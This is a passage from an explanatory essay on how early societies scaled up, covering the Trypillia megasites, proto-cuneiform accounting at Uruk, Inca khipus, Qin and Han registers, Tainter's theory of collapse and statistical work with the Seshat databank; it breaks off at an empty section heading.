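Some settlements grew far larger than these villages without clear signs of rulers. Feinman, in Carballo's volume, summarises data on 155 societies that the anthropologist George Murdock had classified as egalitarian. About two-thirds had settlements of fewer than 200 people, but 16 per cent had settlements of at least 400, and one had a settlement of more than 5,000. Feinman also points out that size and hierarchy are only weakly related among societies of similar size. Among the societies of 50 to 500 people in Johnson's data, population did not correlate with the number of types of political officials.

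Feinman takes this as evidence that people can integrate groups of the same size in different ways. In what he and his colleagues call the corporate mode, people share power, reach decisions by consensus and play down differences in wealth. In the exclusionary mode, individual rulers hold power through personal connections and display their wealth openly. He argues that a group's size makes some arrangements more likely but doesn't determine which one it adopts. Johnson would accept part of this objection, since he also thought population alone was a poor predictor. But Feinman also argues that differences in the size of families and other units can't explain all the remaining variation.

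The most difficult cases for any theory of scalar stress are the Trypillia megasites in Ukraine, from the fourth millennium BC. The largest covered 320 hectares. *The Origins of Trypillia Megasites* (Chapman, Gaydarska and Nebbia 2019) describes them as the largest known settlements in Europe at that time, and possibly in the world. For more than 40 years, most archaeologists regarded the megasites as oversized versions of ordinary permanent farming villages, where tens of thousands of people lived all year (Chapman and Gaydarska 2017, *Can urban agglomerations be seasonal, low-density and egalitarian*). Yet excavators have found no palaces or royal tombs.

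The megasites also appear to exceed limits that the archaeologist Roland Fletcher proposed in *The Limits of Settlement Growth* (1995). Fletcher argued that a settlement can only become so dense before people have more contact with each other than they can tolerate, and can only cover so much land before information can't travel across it well enough to hold the community together. He put the limit on area at roughly 100 hectares for early farming communities, and thought they needed new ways of communicating and of controlling contact to exceed it. The largest megasite covered more than three times that area.

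Graeber and Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), treat the megasites as evidence that large numbers of people could run a city without rulers. They compare them with Basque villages in the Pyrenees, where households think of themselves as forming a circle and pass certain duties to their neighbours in a fixed order. Each household knows when its turn will come, so nobody has to assign the work. This could plausibly coordinate routine tasks among many households, but it works less well for new problems or when a household refuses to take its turn. The Basque villages are also much later, and the comparison doesn't show that the residents of the megasites organised themselves this way.

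One reply to these cases is that far fewer people lived at the megasites, or that most stayed for only part of the year. Chapman (2017) argued that nine independent lines of evidence cast doubt on large permanent populations, and proposed either seasonal settlement or fewer permanent residents. *The making of chalcolithic assembly places* likewise argues for short stays by much smaller populations at megasites such as Nebelivka. These works come largely from one research team based in Durham, so they don't independently confirm each other.

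Gaydarska and Chapman describe three possible models of Nebelivka in *Theory and Practice for Trypillia Megasites*. In the assembly and pilgrimage models, many people came for part of the year and then left. In the distributed governance model, people lived there permanently and several groups shared authority. If either seasonal model is right, Nebelivka was more like the rainy-season villages of central Brazil than like a city. Visitors would still have had to coordinate while together, but they could have put off many disputes until they went home.

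Communities that change with the seasons can also give people temporary authority. Graeber and Wengrow describe peoples of the North American Plains, such as the Cheyenne and Lakota, who gave some men the power to punish others during the summer buffalo hunt. These men lost that power when the large camps broke up. This complicates Johnson's distinction between groups with and without standing rulers, because a community can have a strict chain of command for a few months and none for the rest of the year. Archaeologists would probably find few signs of hierarchy in such a community.

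Another possible answer is low density. A megasite of 320 hectares would have had 32,000 residents at 100 people per hectare, the minimum density implied by Bandy's definition of a large village, but only 3,200 at ten people per hectare. Fletcher allowed that settlements could spread beyond his limit on area if people lived far enough apart. However, low density mainly relieves the stress of unwanted contact. It doesn't make it easier for 3,200 people to agree on something that affects all of them, and the greater distances may make it harder.

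Residents could also have reduced the number of parties that had to agree by forming neighbourhoods or other nested units. For example, 3,200 people in households of five would make 640 households. If about nine households formed a neighbourhood and about nine neighbourhoods formed a district, only eight districts would have to agree. That is close to the highest number of clans per political unit in New Guinea. Nebelivka had assembly houses where such groups could have met. Taljanki, another megasite, had none, so residents of different megasites may have organised themselves differently.

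These replies can protect the theory of scalar stress too easily. Its defenders can explain a large community's rulers as a response to size, and when there are no rulers they can usually suggest nested units, ritual or seasonal visits instead. These suggestions count as evidence only when archaeologists can test them independently, for instance by looking for remains from every season or checking whether people used many of the houses at the same time. A dense, permanent town of several thousand people, with no rulers, no groupings larger than the household and little shared ritual, would be strong evidence against the theory. The megasites do not clearly fit that description, mainly because archaeologists still disagree about how many people lived there and for how long.

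## Writing, accounting and bureaucracy in early states

The people of the Trypillia megasites left no written records, so archaeologists have to work out how they organised themselves from houses, pottery and pits. Archaeologists have much more evidence from Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq. In the fourth millennium BC it grew to about 200 hectares and perhaps 40,000 people or more. Its administrators kept accounts on thousands of clay tablets, which are among the oldest writing in the world.

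### From sealed jars to clay tablets

People in south-west Asia used clay seals to control goods long before they could write. *Seals and signs* (Kelley, Cartolano and Ferrara, 2024) traces the administrative use of stamp seals back to the late seventh millennium BC. An official could tie a jar or a storeroom door shut, cover the knot with clay and press a seal into the clay. Anyone who opened the jar or door had to break the clay, so the official could detect theft without posting a guard. By the middle of the fourth millennium, officials also had cylinder seals, which they rolled across the clay to leave a continuous picture.

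Shortly before the first writing, administrators began enclosing small clay counters, called tokens, in hollow clay balls and rolling their seals over the outside. On some balls they also pressed the tokens into the surface, so people could see what was inside without breaking the ball. In *Tokens and Writing*, the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat dates these markings to about 3300 BC. *Tokens, Writing and (Ac)counting* (Wilding, Rowan and colleagues, 2017) describes the balls as likely records of debts. If so, a lender and a borrower who disagreed about the amount could break the ball open and count the tokens.

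Once the marks outside gave the number, the tokens inside were unnecessary, and administrators pressed similar marks into flat tablets instead. A few tablets combined numbers with one or two signs for a product, such as butter oil, textiles or sheep. The full script, proto-cuneiform, appeared at Uruk soon afterwards. Scholars still dispute or cannot identify what more than half of its roughly 800 signs depict.

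The numbers are easier to read than the words, but the value of a sign depended on what the scribe was counting, as Robert Englund explains in *Accounting in proto-cuneiform*. The same small round impression could mean ten jars of butter oil, about 150 litres of barley or a field of about six hectares. The mathematician Jöran Friberg worked out part of this system in the 1970s. Hans Nissen, Peter Damerow and Englund later published a general account of it in *Archaic Bookkeeping* (1993).

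About 85 per cent of the early tablets are administrative, and the other 15 per cent are mostly lists of words. In the oldest group of tablets, word lists make up less than 1 per cent. Oracc's *Archaic Lexical Texts* describes these lists as an inventory of the signs, and the tools in one list of metals also appear in accounts. The lists may therefore have helped to train the people who kept the accounts.

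These percentages apply only to writing on clay, which survives when wood, leather and reeds have rotted. In China, the oldest large body of writing, from about 1250 BC, consists of records of divination on bones and turtle shells. One of the characters shows a bundle of strips tied together, so scribes there probably wrote on bamboo too, but none of it has survived. The apparent contrast between Mesopotamian accounts and Chinese divination may therefore be partly due to which materials survived. The sample from Uruk is also skewed because many of the tablets were rubbish that builders had used as fill. Still, it is significant that the oldest tablets are almost all accounts, because scribes could have written stories or prayers on clay, as they later did.

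### The dispute over tokens

Schmandt-Besserat has proposed a much longer history for these accounts. She catalogued about 8,000 tokens dating from roughly 9000 to 3100 BC and argued that each shape stood for a particular product. A cone, for example, meant one measure of grain, and two cones meant two measures. In *The Invention of Tokens* she argues that early farmers made tokens to manage redistribution, in which a community pools food and shares it out. In her theory, the growth of cities brought new products and more elaborate tokens, and the signs of the first script were pictures of those tokens.

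Zimansky (1993) tested the theory by entering her catalogue into a database, which came to 7,412 tokens. One of her most persuasive matches was a disc marked with a cross, which looks like the later sign for sheep. He found only 15 examples from all periods, and only three that she had dated to the fourth millennium. There were 60 tokens for "nails" but fewer than 50 for all eleven kinds of textile combined, although textiles are very common in later accounts. He concluded that such numbers virtually disprove the link between elaborate tokens and written words.

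Bennison-Chapman (2018), in *Reconsidering 'Tokens'*, examined almost 3,000 objects from Neolithic villages and collected information from 56 other sites. She found that people used these objects for several purposes, even within one village. Some probably helped with simple counting, but she found no evidence that people shared a system of symbols or that farmers had invented tokens to administer their crops.

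The criticism weakens the theory about words much more than the theory about numbers. Englund thinks Schmandt-Besserat read too much into the tokens, but he has little doubt that the simple ones led to written numbers, because the impressions on the clay balls match the number signs on later tablets. Kelley and colleagues looked for the origin of some word signs in seals instead. They found a few convincing matches, such as a fringed cloth and a jar in a net, which appear on seals that predate writing and later as signs on tablets.

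The later evidence suggests that villagers managed with informal counters and, in some places, seals. Schmandt-Besserat's view of the villages would imply that even communities of a few hundred people needed formal accounts.

### A list of eight people at Uruk

One small tablet from Uruk shows how much a scribe could record with this script. *Babylonian Slaves* (Englund, 2024) interprets it as a list of eight people, probably slaves. Each line begins with a number and a category, followed by one name for each person. Nobody knows how to pronounce the names, so the translations below describe the pictures.

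| Line | Number of people | Category | Names |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Adult (the sign shows a hoe) | "Long-young-bird" |
| 2 | 1 | Child, perhaps four or older | One name |
| 3 | 2 | One-year-old children | "Big-swaddling" and "butteroil-6-bird" with an unclear sign |
| 4 | 2 | Uncertain | Two names |
| 5 | 1 | Uncertain | One name |
| 6 | 1 | Perhaps an old person | One name |
| Total | 8 | A grain scoop, perhaps meaning "exchange" | None |

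The scribe wrote the total in a separate column. The sign beside the total referred to something like a price in later texts, so Englund suspects that someone had bartered for these eight people. A reader could check the list by adding the six numbers or counting the names, so an official who had never met these people could discover that one was missing.

The tablet has no verb and does not record who handed the people over, to whom or why. Its readers must have known this already or learned it from the person who brought the tablet. Early accounts thus saved people from remembering quantities and names, but readers still needed a good deal of local knowledge.

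### What records add to memory

A large organisation has to combine many small reports. A scribe's exercise tablet, possibly from the city of Larsa, shows how this worked. The tablet's basic unit was about 25 litres of barley, probably a labourer's monthly ration. Administrators used an artificial month of 30 days, so a thirtieth of this unit was a day's ration.

The scribe converted nine kinds of food and drink into the amount of barley needed to make them. The first five kinds, probably breads and flour, came to 1,200 items and needed 71 units. Another 6,000 items were daily rations, which needed 6,000/30, or 200 units. The 600 jars of three kinds of beer needed slightly more than 87 units. The total was about 358 units, or 9,000 litres, and malt was totalled separately. A supervisor could compare this one figure with the barley in the storeroom without knowing anything about baking or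 brewing.

Administrators also combined whole tablets. Another entry in Englund's *Babylonian Slaves* describes an account from the town of Jemdet Nasr into which a scribe had copied a smaller account line for line. The larger tablet gives subtotals of 17 and 10 labourers and a total of 27. Since the smaller tablets also survived, anyone could compare them with the copy and find where a mistake was made. If foremen had reported from memory, an inspector would have had to question each of them again, and could not have known whether any had changed his story.

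Records also remain when officials die or move to another post. *Erlenmeyer archaic* (Englund, 2024) describes a brewery account that covers 37 months, the longest period in any of these early texts. A new manager could take over such an account halfway through and still be answerable for the barley.

Written messages can keep their wording over long distances. *Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022) cites an example from the Greek historian Thucydides, in which an Athenian commander in Sicily sent his report home as a letter because he feared that messengers would not repeat his words accurately. The Athenians could also reread the letter during their debate.

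Finally, written records can help people enforce agreements with strangers. Around 1900 BC, merchants from the city of Assur traded at Kanesh, about 1,000 kilometres away in what is now Turkey. Archaeologists have found more than 20,000 tablets there, mostly private letters, loans and contracts. A lender with a sealed and witnessed tablet could prove a debt to people who knew neither party. To collect it, the lender still needed a court, or fellow merchants who would refuse to deal with someone who defaulted. Writing makes cheating easier to prove, but this helps align interests only where someone is willing to punish cheats.

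### Writing as a remedy for control loss

A later Sumerian story from southern Mesopotamia fits Johnson's suggestion that writing was partly a remedy for control loss. In the poem *Enmerkar and the Lord of Aratta*, the king of Uruk writes a speech on clay because it is too long for his messenger to repeat. Scribes copied the poem more than a thousand years after the first tablets, so it is poor evidence of how writing began.

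The earliest tablets are accounts with hardly any verbs, and the oldest known letters from Mesopotamia date from about 2400 BC, many centuries later. If rulers had invented writing to send orders, some of the earliest tablets should contain orders. Officials apparently continued to give instructions by word of mouth for a long time.

Johnson's suggestion works better for reports that travel upwards. Copying a list line for line avoids the losses that build up when each official summarises what the last one remembered. The timing also fits reasonably well. People from Iran to Turkey used similar seals and clay balls, but proto-cuneiform appears only in southern Iraq, where Uruk had become exceptionally large. Kelley and colleagues think the city's growth may have created problems that writing helped to solve, although they call what prompted the invention enigmatic.

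However, accounts would have been useful even in an organisation with only one level, because a single storekeeper can forget who has taken what or lie about it. The early tablets therefore can't show whether scribes wanted to correct distortion between levels, help people remember or catch thieves. Evidence from one city also can't show whether writing usually comes before or after growth. That would require comparing many societies.

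Some kingdoms managed without writing. In West Africa, officials of the kingdom of Dahomey counted its population with pebbles, according to the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. Another anthropologist, Jack Goody, whose work Kohler and colleagues discuss, considered writing necessary only for what he called the bureaucratic state. The distinction is sensible, but his claim is nearly true by definition if a bureaucracy is a government that works through written files. The Inca empire is a harder test because it had an elaborate administration but no conventional writing.

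### Knotted cords and decimal units in the Inca empire

When the Spanish arrived in the 1530s, the Inca ruled perhaps ten million people along about 4,000 kilometres of western South America. Their officials kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords that hang from a main cord. Leland Locke, an American historian of mathematics, showed in 1912 that many khipus record numbers in base ten.

Each hanging cord usually holds one number. The knots for units are near the loose end, with tens above them and hundreds above the tens. A khipu keeper tied 407 as a group of four simple knots in the hundreds position, an empty space in the tens position and a long knot with seven turns in the units position. Long knots appeared only in the units position, so they showed where a number ended. A long knot needs at least two turns, so keepers used a figure-eight knot for a single unit.

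Some khipus include a cord whose number is the sum of those on the other cords in its group. In *Khipu Accounting in Ancient Peru* (2005), Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine arranged seven khipus from Puruchuco, near present-day Lima, in three levels and found that sums of numbers on the lower khipus also appeared on those above. Officials could thus combine local accounts into regional ones, much as the scribe at Jemdet Nasr did, or divide a demand from above among local communities.

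The Inca grouped the households that owed them labour into units of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Above the groups of ten, leaders at successive levels had alternately five or two leaders directly below them, fewer than the six that Johnson considered typical. A province of 10,000 households would have had 133 leaders in charge of 100 households or more. Leaders of ten or fifty were ordinary household heads who acted as foremen, which kept the full-time administration small.

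The Inca often fitted existing communities, with their own leaders, into this scheme, so it was less neat in practice than Spanish writers described. Officials recounted the population and adjusted the units, but a group of "100" could be somewhat larger or smaller. The scheme was still useful because a ruler who wanted one worker in every hundred could ask each leader of 100 for one person.

Perhaps a third of surviving khipus do not follow Locke's rules. Spanish writers reported that keepers also used khipus to recite histories and laws, but nobody has convincingly deciphered a story from one. Keepers may have needed to remember much of what the cords referred to. Cotton and wool rot in wetter places, so most surviving khipus come from the dry coast, and far less is known about the records of the highland capital, Cuzco. Like the first tablets at Uruk, khipus may not have recorded full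 sentences. Even if they recorded only numbers and categories, the Inca case shows that a large state needs durable records more than it needs a way to write down speech.

### Bureaucracy in Qin and Han China

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as an ideal type, a simplified model for comparison with real governments. Officials keep written files and follow fixed rules. Each office has defined duties and a place in a chain of command. Superiors appoint officials for their qualifications and pay them a salary, and officials do not own their posts or the resources that come with them. A new official can therefore continue a predecessor's work, and subjects can expect similar treatment from both.

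The Uruk tablets show files, titles and standard procedures, but they contain very little evidence of how people got their posts. Officials in China under the Qin and Han dynasties came much closer to Weber's model. The state of Qin began to register households in 375 BC, and by 221 BC it had conquered its rivals. Archaeologists found some of its household registers at Liye, in what is now Hunan province.

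The registers are wooden boards divided into five bands, for men, women, boys, girls and other information. One names the head of a household, his wife, a son, a daughter and a slave, and notes that the head was in charge of a group of five households. Members of such groups had to report each other's crimes or risk punishment themselves. The state made neighbours do some of the monitoring that would otherwise have required more officials.

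Laws of the succeeding Han dynasty, found in a tomb of about 186 BC at Zhangjiashan, required local officials and county clerks to check the registers together every year in the eighth month. When a household moved, officials had to forward its details to the new district. One copy of the register stayed in the district and another went to the county office. A corrupt local official who wanted to hide a taxpayer would therefore have had to alter both copies or involve the clerks.

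The Han government reported 12.2 million households and 59.6 million people in AD 2. It had about 120,000 officials, or one for every 500 people. The country had 103 provinces and kingdoms with 1,587 counties, an average of about 15 each. These spans are much wider than six. Written annual reports probably made them possible, because a superior could compare figures for population, land and taxes without supervising everything a governor did. From 106 BC the government sent out 13 regional inspectors, each responsible for about eight provinces. They ranked well below the governors they inspected, so they were more a check on the chain of command than another level within it.

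A reliably copied record could still be false. One surviving report from the province of Donghai, from about 10 BC, counted almost 1.4 million people and claimed that 11,670 of them were at least 90 years old. That is more than 0.8 per cent, an implausible share for an ancient population. Officials looked good if their population grew, and very old people received privileges, so both officials and families may have had reasons to exaggerate. Writing reduced accidental distortion, but superiors still needed inspectors or independent records when subordinates had their own aims.

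### How far a government could reach

Distance, as well as population size, limited early states. A state formed on the Susiana plain in south-western Iran in the fourth millennium BC. Johnson estimated that during its formation the plain's total population grew by 33 per cent, while the population under administration grew by 118 per cent. Yet control from a major centre extended only about 20 kilometres, roughly as far as a person could walk and still return the same day.

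The archaeologist Colin Renfrew found a similar pattern elsewhere. Early states often had territories of about 1,500 square kilometres, with neighbouring centres about 40 kilometres apart. If each centre controlled the land up to halfway to the next, its territory again had a radius of about 20 kilometres. The match does not prove that administration set the limit, because neighbouring states could have stopped each other from expanding.

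Rulers could extend their reach by adding a level of administration. For example, a capital that controlled everything within 20 kilometres could set up six subordinate centres in a ring at that distance, each with the same reach. Together, the seven centres would cover more than three times the original area, and no villager would have to walk more than 20 kilometres to reach one. Johnson noted that this solution was available but not inevitable, and that the early state in Susiana collapsed. The new centres could also become rivals, since their leaders would control people whom the ruler seldom saw.

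With relay posts, the speed of a message no longer depended on one messenger's endurance. The Han laws from Zhangjiashan generally required a post every ten *li*, or about four kilometres. Couriers on foot had to carry documents 200 *li*, about 80 kilometres, in a day and a night, and faced legal punishment if they were late. Qin officials had to record the date and time they sent or received a document, which made it possible to work out who had caused a delay.

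The Inca used relay runners too. Spanish writers credited them with about 240 kilometres a day, so a message could cover 2,000 kilometres in eight or nine days, compared with 50 days for a traveller who walked 40 kilometres a day. Runners could carry khipus and spoken messages, but not a province's maize. Johnson thought the limit in Susiana probably came from the burden of travel on rural people who took part in the centre's economy, which faster messages would not have reduced.

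For the same reason, transport can matter more than distance. Kohler and colleagues note that by about 3100 BC, Egyptian kings ruled a territory some 1,000 kilometres long with few cities. Most of their subjects lived near the Nile, where boats could travel north with the current and south with the prevailing wind. Such a state could move officials, soldiers and grain much more easily than one that relied on land transport.

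### Taxation and coercion

Rulers used much of this administration to keep track of whom they could tax or put to work. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued in *Tristes Tropiques* (1955) that the main function of early writing was to make it easier to enslave people. He began with an incident among the Nambikwara of Brazil, who had no writing. A chief drew wavy lines on paper and pretended to read from them while he handed out gifts, apparently to impress his followers. But the trick did not make him powerful, and many of his followers later abandoned him.

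In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argued that early states depended on grain, which was easy to tax, and on lists of the people and fields that produced it. Cereals ripen above ground at a predictable time, and collectors can measure, store and transport them, whereas a farmer can leave cassava in the ground and dig it up when the tax collector has gone. Kohler and colleagues report that Scott considered it almost impossible to imagine even the earliest states without systematic numerical records. Scott also thought that many subjects were captives and that others fled when they could.

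The tablets offer some support for this. Scribes recorded groups of labourers in the same format as herds, with subtotals by sex and age, and marked children and young animals with the same number sign. One account lists at least 211 people. Englund thinks many of these people were probably captives, but he is not certain that the similar format means administrators regarded them as livestock. Such lists are also rare, with only about a dozen found among more than 5,000 tablets and fragments from excavations at Uruk. Most accounts concern goods, although the people who supplied them may have had little choice.

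People outside the government also used records. The merchants of Kanesh wrote contracts to protect their investments. In 1561, the leaders of Hatun Xauxa, in Peru, used khipus in a Spanish court to account for what they had supplied to the conquerors, and what the conquerors had looted, since 1533. Although the court was part of a colonial government, the khipus gave a conquered people evidence that their rulers could not easily dismiss, mainly because a powerful person cannot change a record merely by insisting on a different memory.

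Taxation can also give rulers a reason to serve their subjects. Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher compared 30 states in *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008). Rulers who depended on taxes from ordinary people tended to provide more public goods, such as roads and courts, than those who lived off their own estates or controlled foreign trade. This is a correlation, and people who receive roads may still be paying under threat. But it shows that an efficient tax register is not enough to tell how a government treats its taxpayers.

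Scott's argument therefore explains why rulers wanted records better than it explains everything records did. It also matters for judging integration, because a register may help a government coordinate millions of people who would leave if they could. Their interests are aligned with the ruler's only while the punishment for disobedience is credible.

### Diminishing returns to administration

Even willing taxpayers have to support the officials who count them. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, specialists and rules. They start with the solutions that work best and use the fewest resources, so later ones tend to use more and achieve less.

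Suppose a kingdom's first hundred tax officials collect 1,000 tonnes of grain. A second hundred, sent to more remote villages, collect another 400 tonnes, and a third hundred collect only 150. Each group consumes 200 tonnes, so the third consumes 50 tonnes more than it collects, although total tax revenue is still rising. If a war or drought then strikes, the kingdom has little in reserve, and some provinces may do better on their own.

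Tainter's main example was the western Roman Empire. At first, captured treasure covered the cost of conquest, but once expansion slowed, Rome had to fund its garrisons and officials from ordinary harvests. Emperors reduced the silver in the coinage, then enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. Tainter argued that by the fifth century, many people had little reason to defend the empire.

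The eastern half of the empire had similar institutions and outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years. It was richer and its capital was easier to defend, so diminishing returns cannot fully explain the western collapse. Tainter later argued that the eastern empire survived the crisis of the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration. This fits his theory, but it means the theory allows for both collapse and recovery. The theory is therefore hard to test unless researchers can measure costs and benefits in advance, and the benefits of a court, a wall and a census have no common unit.

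Yang and colleagues found that larger organisations have a smaller share of managers, which shows that size alone need not make administration more burdensome. This does not refute Tainter, who was concerned with what a society gains from each additional attempt to solve a problem.

New techniques can also improve the returns. The earliest scripts were hard to learn because they had many signs, and governments needed scribes, schools and archives to use them. Kohler and colleagues describe how syllabic scripts, and then alphabets, made writing progressively easier to learn. More people could then keep their own records, and governments had more potential clerks. Tainter acknowledged that innovations and new sources of energy could postpone the decline in returns, but he expected it to resume once people had used up the easiest gains.

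## Statistical comparisons across societies

A theory that fits Uruk or Rome may not fit other societies. Researchers have therefore compared many societies to see whether larger ones reliably have more officials, more levels of authority and better records, and which of these changes comes first.

### Population and types of political official

The anthropologist Melvin Ember (1963) compared 24 societies. For each, he recorded the population of its largest territory under a single government and how many types of political official it had. Johnson took the logarithms of both numbers and calculated how the correlation changed as he included larger societies.

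| Population range | Societies | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50–500 | 10 | −0.02 |
| 50–1,000 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 50–5,000 | 17 | 0.63 |
| 50–10,000 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 50–75,000 | 23 | 0.83 |
| 50–20,000,000 | 24 | 0.91 |

The last row adds only Thailand, which had 20 million people and at least 100 types of official. Johnson usually left Thailand out because one extreme case can strongly affect a correlation.

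A correlation tends to be stronger when the cases cover a wider range. For example, age predicts height very well among people aged two to 18, but poorly among nine- and ten-year-olds. Ember's figures therefore show that kingdoms have more kinds of official than camps do, but they provide little evidence about whether a village of 400 needs more than a village of 200. Ten cases are also too few to show that size makes no difference in small societies, because the correlation of −0.02 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.64 to 0.62, and adding two more societies raised it to 0.61.

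Plotting types of official per 1,000 people against population builds in a negative correlation, because population is on both axes. Suppose every society had ten types of official. A group of 100 people would have 100 types per 1,000 people, and a kingdom of a million would have 0.01. The plot would slope steeply downwards even though population had no effect on the number of types.

More generally, if the number of types is proportional to N^b, where N is population, the number per person is proportional to N^(b − 1), which falls as population grows whenever b is less than one. Even if the number of types and population were unrelated and their logarithms varied equally, the log of types per person would have a correlation of about −0.71 with the log of population. Errors in population estimates add to the problem, because an overestimate moves a society right and down on the plot. Such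 a plot therefore can't show that large societies govern themselves more efficiently. It is better to estimate b directly, as Yang and colleagues did for managers.

Carneiro (1967) found a similar relationship between population and organisation in 46 societies that each consisted of a single community. This restriction is useful because a single community can't grow by conquering another village and keeping its chief. However, a village that split would enter the sample as two small societies, so the correlation doesn't show how often growth leads to more organisation.

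*Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) found the same general pattern in a much larger sample of 1,121 traditional societies. It graded them from one (no political authority above the local community) to five (a state with several tiers). Average population rose from about 5,000 at grade one to 1.6 million at grade five, or about 4.5 times per grade. Territory and population density each roughly doubled with each grade.

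Hamilton and colleagues counted everyone in an ethnic or linguistic population, so the factor of 4.5 is not a span of control. At the lowest grade, those 5,000 people lived in many independent communities. More complex societies tended to be larger, but the grades overlapped considerably in size, so a large population was not necessarily complex.

### How the Seshat database codes polities

These studies cover each society at a single moment, so they can't show what changed first. Seshat: Global History Databank, a project founded in 2011, follows places through time. Its researchers chose regions around the world, including some where complex politics arose early and others where it arose late. At 100-year intervals from the Neolithic until the Industrial Revolution, where the evidence allows, they describe the polity that occupied each region. If a region had many small independent villages,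 they describe a typical one.

Research assistants do most of the coding with advice from specialists. Many of the more than 1,500 variables record only whether something was present. For example, a polity has full-time bureaucrats only if its administrators have no other role, so a chief who also keeps the accounts doesn't count. Others are scales, such as a money scale running from none, through tokens and precious metals, to coins and paper currency.

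Most of the analyses below combine 51 of these variables into nine "complexity characteristics". Four measure scale: the polity's population, its territory, the population of its largest settlement and its number of hierarchical levels. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

*Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022) reports disputes over the accuracy and objectivity of the coding, the narrow range of societies and the attempt to turn history into a science. According to Kohler and colleagues, the archaeologist Steven Wernke argued that Seshat's scale for writing assumes that signs stand for speech sounds, but Inca khipus probably don't. The Inca empire therefore scores low on information processing, although its khipus, roads and relay runners did much of the same work as writing and couriers elsewhere.

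### One main dimension of complexity

In 2018, Peter Turchin and others in the Seshat project applied principal component analysis to the nine characteristics. The first component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between polities, accounted for 77 per cent of that variation. All nine characteristics contributed to it about equally. Turchin's team concluded that the main features of complex societies evolve together in predictable ways across the world.

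The 77 per cent figure depends partly on the design. The team had chosen characteristics they expected to rise together, and a sample that runs from villages to empires will produce strong correlations for the same reason Ember's did. *The two types of society* largely replicated the result with a cluster analysis, which sorts polities into groups with similar features. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one statistical method, but the analysis used the same 51 variables, so it can't reveal errors in the coding.

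### The Scale and Information Thresholds

Shin, Price and colleagues reanalysed the same 414 observations of 285 polities in 30 regions in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020). They studied the second component, which captures only 6 per cent of the variation, and argued that a small component can still have a clear structure. For example, if points follow a long wave from left to right, nearly all the variation is horizontal, but a single component would miss the wave.

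| Characteristic | First component | Second component |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polity territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Population of largest settlement | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Polity population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Hierarchical levels | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Texts | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The numbers show how strongly each characteristic is related to each component. The first component measures overall complexity. A polity scores high on the second if it is stronger in information processing than its overall complexity would suggest, and low if it is stronger in scale.

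Shin and colleagues then averaged the second score for polities with similar first scores. As overall complexity rose, the average fell until the first score reached about −2.5, rose until about −0.5, and then fell again. They inferred that polities first grow mainly in scale, then mainly develop writing, money and texts, and then grow mainly in scale again. They called −2.5 the Scale Threshold and −0.5 the Information Threshold. In their interpretation, a polity that reaches the Scale Threshold has trouble growing further until it can store and handle more information, and it has largely solved that problem once it passes the Information Threshold.

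Kohler and colleagues used a few polities near each threshold to convert these scores into populations. Those near the Scale Threshold, such as Iceland in AD 1000, had a median of about 23,000 people and a mean of 48,000. Those near the Information Threshold had a median of 87,000 and a mean of 300,000. The largest settlements in the two groups were similar in size, with medians of 5,400 and 7,000 people. Both thresholds are far above the 150 or so people at which some villages split, so they concern the administration of many communities rather than agreement within one.

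The Kansai region of Japan is a good example of the second transition. Its score rose from −0.57 in AD 400 to 0.20 in AD 500 and 1.64 in AD 600. By then it had a palace and a national treasury, and had borrowed a script and fiscal policies from China. Its dominant clan also considerably expanded the area it controlled in the fifth and sixth centuries.

The order of growth may partly reflect how Seshat measures things. Small societies nearly all score zero for writing, so at first only their scale can vary. Once a polity has a full script, every listed type of text and paper money, its scores for these can't rise further, though its population can still grow. Any feature with a floor and a ceiling that spreads among middle-sized polities would produce roughly the same fall, rise and fall. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that such a ceiling could explain why the largest polities look so similar.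 The pattern shows that writing and money generally spread among polities of intermediate complexity, but not that a lack of writing had been holding those polities back.

A polity could also reach the Information Threshold without writing, because its score combines nine characteristics. Kohler and colleagues list the Middle Yellow River region in 3000 BC as an example near it. People there marked their pots, but the oldest large body of Chinese writing dates from more than 1,700 years later.

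### The Old World and the Americas

The rise between the thresholds was nearly universal in the Old World regions, but not in the Americas. Most American polities in the sample stayed near −3.5 on the first component. Cahokia, a large settlement near present-day St Louis, peaked at −2.57 in AD 1200, just short of the Scale Threshold. Only the Inca polity at Cuzco passed the Information Threshold, scoring 0.02 in AD 1500, and its score of −2.26 on the second component was extremely low.

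Shin and colleagues suggested that few American societies developed writing because few grew large enough to need it. They thought the most promising explanation for the difference in scale was the shortage of animals that could carry people or heavy loads. The Andes were a partial exception, since llamas could carry goods but not riders, and the largest American polity in their sample arose there.

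This explanation depends on very little evidence, because only six of the 30 regions are in the Americas and the sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. One of the six, the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, also fits the explanation poorly. Shin and colleagues treat Cuzco as the only American case to cross the Scale Threshold, but Oaxaca had a script many centuries before AD 900, when Kohler and colleagues place it near that threshold.

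The Maya are a bigger problem, because they had elaborate writing but small polities. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the relevant population might be the whole network of interacting Maya polities. They make a similar point about classical Greece, where Athens drew on ideas and trade from far beyond its borders. This is plausible, since scribes and merchants cross borders. But without a rule for deciding where a network ends, one could explain away almost any small literate polity by assigning it to a larger network.

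### Collapse from a mismatch

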